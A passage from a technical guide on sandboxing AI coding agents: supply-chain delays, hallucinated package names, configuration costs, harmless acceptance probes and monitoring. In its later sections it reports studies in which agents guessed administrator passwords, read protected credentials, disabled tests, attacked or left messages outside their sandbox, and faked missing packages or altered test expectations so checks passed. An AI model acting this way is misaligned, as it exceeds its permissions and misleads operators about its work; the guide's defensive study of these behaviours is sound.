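When a project does update, waiting a day gives researchers time to find malicious releases. pnpm added its `minimumReleaseAge` setting on the grounds that registries usually remove such versions within an hour. The default has been one day since version 11, according to pnpm. npm has offered a similar optional setting since version 11.10.0, and makandra's *Baseline npm security* recommends setting it to four days. uv can ignore everything published after a chosen date, according to Astral, but this is also off by default.

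The TanStack attack suggests that waiting one day before installing a new release is often enough. An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. TanStack marked the malicious versions as deprecated within the hour, and npm removed them later that evening. Users who installed new releases immediately did not have this protection. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the attack reached the company the same day.

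In the TanStack and Tensorlake attacks, researchers raised the alarm within half an hour, so detection doesn't seem to depend on thousands of ordinary users installing the package first. This weakens the objection that if everyone waited to install new versions, nobody would discover the malicious ones. Waiting helps less when malicious code stays inactive for weeks or is in an obscure package that few researchers examine.

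The delay also applies to the corrected version. Cline's maintainers deprecated their bad release, which added a warning but left the release in the registry. With a one-day delay, the bad version would have been old enough to install for about eight hours the next day while its replacement was still too new. A package manager that ignored the deprecation could have chosen the bad version during that time.

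For urgent fixes, pnpm lets users exempt a single package or version from the delay. A news organisation that uses the delay wrote on pnpm's website (2025) that it had to unlearn the habit of treating the newest version as the best. An agent may need an instruction not to assume this, since it could otherwise waste time trying to get around the delay.

pnpm can also reject a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier releases. This optional check would have missed the TanStack attack, because the attacker published through the project's genuine release process. It would probably have missed Cline's too, since Cline added proof of origin only after the attack.

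### Package names that models invent

A language model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. Normally the install fails, but an attacker can register the name and wait for an agent to install it. Researchers call this slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6–5.0% of the packages in the answers didn't exist. In an earlier study with the same questions, commercial models from 2023 and 2024 had averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. The one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, produced nonexistent package names about as often as the commercial ones.

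These rates count a name as invented only if it was missing from the registry when the model produced it. Churilov checked each name twice in November 2026 and allowed for packages registered after the model named them. The analysis also excluded most cases where a model correctly imported a library whose package has a different name. These corrections cut every model's rate by about a fifth compared with earlier versions of the paper.

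All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' products. But attackers don't seem to be registering many of the invented names. Of the 2,282, 25 (about 1%) were registered within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who reserved the names to keep attackers out.

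Churilov had accidentally published the list of shared names in April, which made it possible to test whether publicity attracts attackers. Published names were no more likely to gain an owner than unpublished ones, but the test was too small to detect less than about a tenfold increase.

If invented names are equally likely to be registered whether models suggest them often or rarely, these figures imply that roughly one package recommendation in 2,000 would lead to a name that someone registered after the model invented it. Many of those packages may be harmless. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed them.

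The rate for agents may be lower, because Churilov tested single answers without letting the models search a registry or read documentation. It may be higher for small models that run on a programmer's own computer. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) collected 823 package names from such models and flagged 179 as suspicious. About half of those, or 11% of the total, didn't exist. Most of the others were real packages with suspicious details. One example is `skimage`, which a model may confuse with the image library `scikit-image`.

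*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that malicious instruction files can steer coding agents towards packages of the attacker's choice, so attackers may not have to wait for a model to make a mistake.

Lockfiles don't help when an agent adds a new package, and a one-day delay does little if the attacker registered the name months ago. An operator can set a package mirror to supply only approved packages, which blocks packages whose names the agent invented but makes the agent wait for approval whenever it needs a package that isn't on the list. A less strict mirror could automatically allow packages that have existed for years and have many users, and send the rest to a person for review.

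## Choosing a configuration and testing it

An operator has to combine an isolation boundary, network rules and a way of supplying packages. Four questions narrow the choice:

1. Whose code and data are at risk?
2. How many sandboxes start each day?
3. How often do the dependencies change?
4. Does the agent have to add packages itself?

The order of the questions matters because the answer about code and data sets the minimum acceptable protection. The other answers show the operator how to save time without going below that minimum.

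### Working through the questions

If a programmer watches an agent work on their own project, a process sandbox that hides their credentials may be enough. For unattended sessions, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a boundary around all of Claude Code. If sandboxes on one server belong to different customers, each needs a stronger boundary, such as a microVM, and they shouldn't share anything writable.

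Considering the host and the network separately makes it easier to choose a configuration. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this when it tests advanced models. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a protocol that classifies isolation by the tools a model can use, its separation from the host and its network access. An agent that works on trusted code with customer records mainly needs strict network limits. An agent that runs unknown programs in an otherwise empty sandbox has little to leak but needs strong isolation from the host.

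Whether a speed-up is worth the work of maintaining it depends on how many sandboxes are run. A shared cache that saves six seconds per session would save one minute a day across 10 sessions, but about 33 hours a day across the 20,000 that a company might run when training a model.

Frequent dependency changes make snapshots less useful. If 200 sessions start in a day and the lockfile changes twice, about 100 sessions use each snapshot. With five sessions and five changes, only about one session uses each snapshot, so making it saves nothing. Frequent changes affect a package cache less, because a change to one package usually means only a few downloads.

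If agents never add packages, the sandbox can run without a network connection. Otherwise it needs access to a registry or mirror, and private storage for its downloads. An agent's first command doesn't reliably show everything it will need. In sessions where agents loaded new packages after their first step, Sivaraman and colleagues found that requests for new packages continued until step 3.7 on average. How often agents changed the project's lockfile in past sessions is a better guide.

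### A worked example with four configurations

Suppose 20 programmers at one company start 200 agent sessions a day on the web shop. Each session begins with a fresh copy of the project, which has a lockfile and uses pnpm. The estimates rest on these numbers:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions running at once | 20, one per programmer | Assumed |
| Session length | 8 minutes | Median in *AgentCgroup*, rounded |
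| Commands per session | 30 | Assumed |
| Start a process sandbox | 0.03 s per command | Wang and Zheng's estimate |
| Start a container | 0.6 s | Khan's measurement, rounded |
| Boot a microVM | 0.3 s | Assumed, within the reported range |
| Resume a memory snapshot | 1 s | E2B's estimate |
| Install with an empty cache | 8.6 s | pnpm's benchmark |
| Install from a mounted cache | 2.3 s | Assumed, from the earlier cache example |
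| Installed packages | 1 GB | pnpm's benchmark project |
| System image | 1 GB | Assumed |
| Memory saved in a snapshot | 2 GB | Assumed |
| New files in each resumed microVM | 0.2 GB | Assumed |

The process sandbox runs on each programmer's computer and can write to the pnpm store that the programmer uses for other projects. Bubblewrap mounts the store and the workspace separately, so pnpm has to copy files between them. The container runs on a shared server with a read-only store and a private writable layer. Both can contact only the public npm registry.

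One microVM has no network connection and starts from a snapshot that already contains the packages. The other starts without packages and installs them all from the public registry. The harness stays outside the sandbox in all four configurations. The estimates leave out the time to copy in the project's source code.

| Configuration | Wait per session | Wait for 200 sessions | Storage with 20 running |
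|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox, writable cache | 3.2 s | 11 min | 40 GB across 20 computers |
| Container, read-only cache, private layer | 2.9 s | 10 min | 22 GB |
| MicroVM from a snapshot, no network | 1.0 s | 3 min, plus any blocked sessions | 8 GB |
| MicroVM, fresh install from the registry | 8.9 s | 30 min | 21 GB |

The process sandbox's 3.2 seconds cover 30 starts at 0.03 seconds each and one install. It uses 1 GB for the store and 1 GB for the project's packages on each computer. The container setup needs one image, one store and 20 copies of the packages. The snapshot takes up 4 GB, and the 20 microVMs that start from it add another 4 GB. pnpm's benchmark connection could carry at most 215 MB in 8.6 seconds, so 200 fresh installs would download up to 43 GB a day.

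The 200 sessions last about 1,600 minutes in total. Even the slowest configuration adds less than 2% to that, so the operator should give more weight to what a compromised session could reach:

| Configuration | Can read | Can change | Can contact | Flaw needed to reach the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox, writable cache | The project and, by default in Claude Code, nearly all the programmer's files | The project and packages that other projects install | The registry | One in the programmer's kernel, or none if another project runs an altered package |
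| Container, read-only cache, private layer | The project and the cached packages | Its own copy of both | The registry | One in the server's kernel, which also exposes other containers |
| MicroVM from a snapshot, no network | The project and anything saved in the snapshot | Its own copy of both | Nothing | One in the virtualization software, usually after taking over the guest kernel |
| MicroVM, fresh install from the registry | The project | Its own copy | The registry | One in the virtualization software, usually after taking over the guest kernel |

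In every configuration, a compromised session can hide malicious code in the changes it returns to the programmer. If the session can reach the registry, it can also publish stolen source code there, unless the proxy blocks uploads.

The writable cache is hard to justify because it is no faster than the container and lets one bad session alter every project on the programmer's computer. For a company's own code, the container is a reasonable choice. An operator who expects agents to attack the sandbox itself, as OpenAI's did, can use a microVM with a fresh install, which has a separate kernel but takes six seconds longer per session.

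### Which assumptions would change the choice

The snapshot without a network is fastest only if agents almost never need a new package. If we assume that 5% of 200 daily sessions need one, and that each waits 10 minutes for someone to rebuild the snapshot, the 10 blocked sessions would wait a total of 100 minutes a day. That would make this the slowest configuration by far.

The snapshot saves 6.3 minutes a day compared with the container, so a single 10-minute delay cancels the gain. It saves time overall only if fewer than about one session in 300 gets blocked, or about one in 75 when compared with the fresh install. The operator could instead let the snapshot microVM contact a package mirror. Most sessions would still start in a second and few would get blocked, but malicious code could then attack the mirror or send messages through it.

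If the 200 sessions belonged to several customers, the operator should rule out the container, however fast it is, because the customers would share a kernel.

The choice of package manager affects the waiting time more than most of these decisions. With npm's benchmark times, the total wait would be 44 minutes a day with the container and 92 minutes with the fresh install. Without a lockfile, fresh npm installs would take more than five hours a day in total.

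Storage matters little for one project, but the amount needed grows with the number of different environments. In *AgentCgroup*, 114 images took up 456 GB, an average of 4 GB each, so 100 snapshots of the assumed size would need about 400 GB. Sharing images between tasks can greatly reduce the total. According to Yuan and colleagues, the 50,000 tasks in SWE-smith share images that take up 295 GB, less than half as much as the 500 separate images for SWE-bench Verified.

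Keeping each sandbox's disk for later investigation could also use a lot of space. After a week at 200 sessions a day, the containers' package copies alone would take up 1.4 TB, while the snapshot microVMs' new files would take up 0.28 TB.

### Acceptance tests with harmless probes

The same setting can mean different things in different products. In Claude Code, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and a command that needs a new domain has to wait for approval. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a setting with the same name in the company's coding agent, but there an empty list allows every domain. An operator who copied an empty list from Claude Code to Cortex Code could open the sandbox to the whole internet. Trying to reach a domain that should be blocked would reveal the mistake.

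These probes do no damage, even if the sandbox fails to stop them:

| What to test | Command for the agent to run | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing outside the workspace | `touch ~/sandbox-probe` | An error, or no such file on the host |
| Contacting an unlisted host | `curl -m 10 https://example.com` | An error instead of a web page |
| Contacting it without the proxy | `curl -m 10 --noproxy '*' https://example.com` | An error instead of a web page |
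| Writing to a cache mounted at `/store` | `touch /store/sandbox-probe` | An error |
| Reading a private key | `test -r ~/.ssh/id_ed25519 && echo readable` | No output |
| Finding secrets in environment variables | `bash -c 'compgen -e'` | No variables that hold real secrets |
| Finding traces of an earlier session | `find / -name session-probe 2>/dev/null` | No output |

The harness has to run the probe commands the same way it runs the agent's other commands. Anthropic warns that commands a user types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it. If Claude offers to retry a failed probe outside the sandbox, the user should decline.

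In a container or microVM, `touch ~/sandbox-probe` may succeed because the sandbox has its own home folder. The operator then has to check that the file hasn't appeared in the host's home folder.

The key probe prints only whether the file is readable, and `compgen -e` lists the names of environment variables without their values. This keeps secrets out of the output, all of which the harness sends to the model. An even safer test is for the operator to put a decoy key on the host and ask the agent to find it.

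By default, Claude Code fails the key test on any computer that has such a key, so the user has to name each file and variable to block. The user can mask some of these credentials instead. The proxy then replaces a placeholder with the real value, much as Claude Code's cloud sessions do with GitHub tokens. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, a feature Anthropic still calls experimental. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file completely.

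Claude Code's built-in tools run outside the per-command sandbox, so the operator should also ask the agent to open the decoy key with Read and the unlisted website with WebFetch.

The cache test needs a second step if the package manager uses hard links. The operator can add a comment to an installed file in a test project and check whether the cached copy changes. If it does, the sandbox can alter the cache without writing to the cache folder.

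To test whether a session leaves traces, the operator has it create a file called `session-probe` in its home folder, in `/tmp` and in every mounted folder it can write to. The operator then ends that session, starts another for a different user and searches for the file. If the sandboxes use a package mirror, the first session should also try to upload a file to it. OpenAI's agents left messages in a package service, where a search of the sandbox's own disk would not have found them.

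A sandbox that blocks everything would pass all these tests, so the operator also has to run a normal install and the project's own tests. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* also recommends checking that the settings don't block legitimate work. A normal install can also reveal a missing settings file. If Anthropic's sandbox runtime can't find its usual settings file, it starts anyway with the network blocked and few writable folders, so a request to the registry fails even though the operator meant to allow it.

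In a University of Cambridge tutorial, users watch Docker Sandboxes block a request before they allow the domains they need. Automated checks can repeat such tests after every update. claude-sandbox's *Verification checks* describes 18 pass-or-fail checks for a Claude Code sandbox, followed by 10 attempts to break out if all the checks pass. Any failure makes the command return an error, so a build server can reject the new configuration.

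### When the sandbox fails to start

Claude Code's process sandbox is off until the user enables it. Even then, according to Anthropic, if a required program such as bubblewrap is missing or the system isn't supported, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. In an unattended job, nobody may see the warning, so a routine change to a server image could remove the protection without causing any task to fail.

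The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead. Anthropic recommends it for organisations that require a sandbox, together with a setting that stops the model from retrying commands outside it. An administrator can also block the folders where credentials are usually stored:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
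    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"]
    }
  }
}
```

Blocking `~/.ssh` can stop Git from logging in with SSH keys. On native Windows, where the sandbox doesn't run, these settings make Claude Code exit every time.

Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` matters because Claude Code can sometimes retry a command outside the sandbox without prompting the user. For example, a standing rule that allows all `curl` commands also covers retries outside the sandbox. Even with this setting, commands on the `excludedCommands` list run outside the sandbox.

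An operator can test the hard failure by removing bubblewrap from a spare Linux machine and starting a session, at which point Claude Code should refuse to start. Other harnesses need an equivalent test. A script that falls back to an ordinary shell when its microVM fails to start will run commands without the microVM's isolation, however good the microVM is.

### Exceptions that accumulate

People add exceptions to a sandbox when it blocks their work, and Claude Code can make these exceptions permanent. If a user approves a domain and chooses not to be asked again, the domain stays allowed in later sessions. Claude Code also combines the path lists from the user's, the project's and the administrator's settings, so each can add exceptions to the others.

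The most dangerous exceptions take a command out of the sandbox completely. Anthropic warns that if such an exception covers a script in the workspace, Claude can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access. An exception for `docker *` allows everything Docker can do on the host. If a command only needs access to one more folder, the operator should allow that folder rather than run the command outside the sandbox.

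NVIDIA recommends asking a person each time an action would break the isolation rules, and considers a single approval that covers many later actions inadequate. Its team also tries to keep these requests rare to avoid approval fatigue. A company blocks all access to its most sensitive files without exception, allows ordinary work in the workspace, permits a few specific operations that tools need, and sends only the remaining cases to a person.

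An operator can count the exceptions to the sandbox rules every month and record who needs each one and when it expires. If many users add the same exception, the base configuration probably lacks something. Logs of blocked actions help distinguish a tool that needs access to one more folder from an agent that is trying random ways to get out of the sandbox.

### Stale dependencies

The first sign of an out-of-date cache or snapshot is usually a slower start. With pnpm, an install that finds every package in place is almost instant. If installs start to take several seconds in sandboxes made from a snapshot, the lockfile has probably changed since the snapshot was built. The operator can record the install time for every session and rebuild the snapshot when it rises.

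In a sandbox without a network, the install fails instead. A more confusing failure can occur if the harness treats the snapshot as current and skips the install. The agent may then test its changes against old versions and report success, while the release build uses the new versions and fails. The harness can prevent this by comparing a hash of the project's lockfile with the hash stored with the snapshot.

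### Repeated failed installs

An agent can spend a long time trying to install a package that it can never get from inside the sandbox. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to problems that only someone outside the sandbox can fix. It added 12 kinds of fault, such as a read-only disk or a missing dependency, to 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

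For every permanent fault, the researchers defined what evidence an agent should see before stopping. With a missing dependency, the agent had to see both an import error and a failed install or download. Agents gathered enough evidence after about 7.5 steps on average. In the cases that needed outside help, 98.6% of runs reached that point, but about a third still continued until they ran out of steps.

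Some agents guessed administrator passwords, read protected credentials or disabled tests. In every case the researchers detected, the agent already had enough evidence to stop. A series of failed installs can therefore be an early warning of an attempt to get around the sandbox.

Giving the agents a tool for requesting human help cut the share of runs that exhausted their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share with an unsafe action after the stopping point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents made a few unnecessary requests, and one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool. For that model, the researchers added a monitor outside the agent that recognised the pattern of failures and prompted a review of the remaining work. After the researchers repaired the environment, the model's success rate was 21.8% with the monitor and 7.6% without it.

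A monitor should flag a session when the same package fails to install three times, or when the proxy refuses the same host three times. These are better triggers than repeated commands alone, because it is normal to rerun a test after changing the code. In *AgentCgroup*, 85% of one model's tasks and 97% of the other's included at least three consecutive runs of the same test command. The threshold of three is a starting point, and the operator should adjust it against real logs.

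The person who receives the request also needs to know what the agent has finished. Chen and colleagues found that the requests almost always named the problem, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress or what it had tested. The harness can attach the current changes and the last test results automatically.

### Agents that fabricate a missing dependency

An agent may also hide a failed install by writing a fake package with the same name. The tests then pass even though the real software is missing. Matter (2026) studied this at Uppsala University in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, using projects that no agent could set up honestly.

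Each of the four initial test projects needed a package that the agent couldn't obtain. One package was on a private server that required a login, another was on a company network, the third was available only through its vendor, and the fourth was on a server whose security certificate the sandbox didn't trust. The tests could therefore pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests.

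Matter ran these projects in Repo2Run and SetupX, two harnesses that use agents to prepare software for testing. In the first runs, agents almost always tried a normal install and then wrote a fake substitute. Both harnesses reported success. Repo2Run checks only whether the testing tool can find and load the tests. SetupX also uses agents to inspect the result, but they accepted fake substitutes too.

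A written rule helped only partly. In SetupX, the model Qwen3.5-Plus fabricated the package in all 16 runs without a rule and in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt forbade it. When the rule was in the project's contributor instructions, which many agents never opened, the model fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs. Some agents mentioned the rule and then broke it. One described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

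Agents sometimes found the missing package instead of fabricating one. When Matter removed publicly available components from three real projects, SetupX found and restored the originals. In a fourth project, the tests needed a secret key that the agent couldn't get, so it invented one and changed the test's expected result to match.

Matter then built a simpler harness to compare safeguards, using more realistic versions of two of the impossible projects. Each count is out of 16 runs:

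| Safeguard | Fabricated: Qwen3.5-Plus | Fabricated: GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also forbids fake packages | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that forbids fake packages, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule and reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

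With only the direct rule, Qwen mostly obeyed it, but the other 13 runs continued to the 60-step limit. When Qwen also had the reporting tool and filing a report ended the run, it reported failure in 15 of the 16 runs.

The last combination needed changes before it worked in the existing harnesses. In SetupX, fabrication fell from 15 of 16 runs to 7 when reporting was added as another text command. It fell to none when every action, including reporting, was a structured tool call. Repo2Run still had 13 fabricated results with structured calls. These stopped only after Matter replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which strongly emphasised passing the tests, and removed a reminder repeated after every step. On a project that could be set up properly, the safeguards caused no failures or false reports.

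These results come from small samples, two models and two impossible projects. Matter also chose the best safeguard for Qwen and then tested it in the other harnesses with the same projects, so the safeguard may work less well elsewhere. The counts show what agents do when a package is unavailable, not how often that happens. Still, it happens whenever an agent needs a package that is missing from a snapshot without network access, or one that is in a private registry whose token has expired.

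An operator can reduce the risk by telling the agent not to write substitutes for missing packages, and by giving it a tool to report the problem and end the session. The harness should count such a report as an acceptable result.

The operator can also check the agent's work by reinstalling from the lockfile and running the tests in a fresh sandbox, much as *ICAE-Bench* does when it grades agents. This exposes a fake package that the agent put in the old sandbox's installed files, but not one that it added to the project itself, because the project is copied into the fresh sandbox. A reviewer has to look for new files or folders named after a dependency, and for tests whose expected results have changed.
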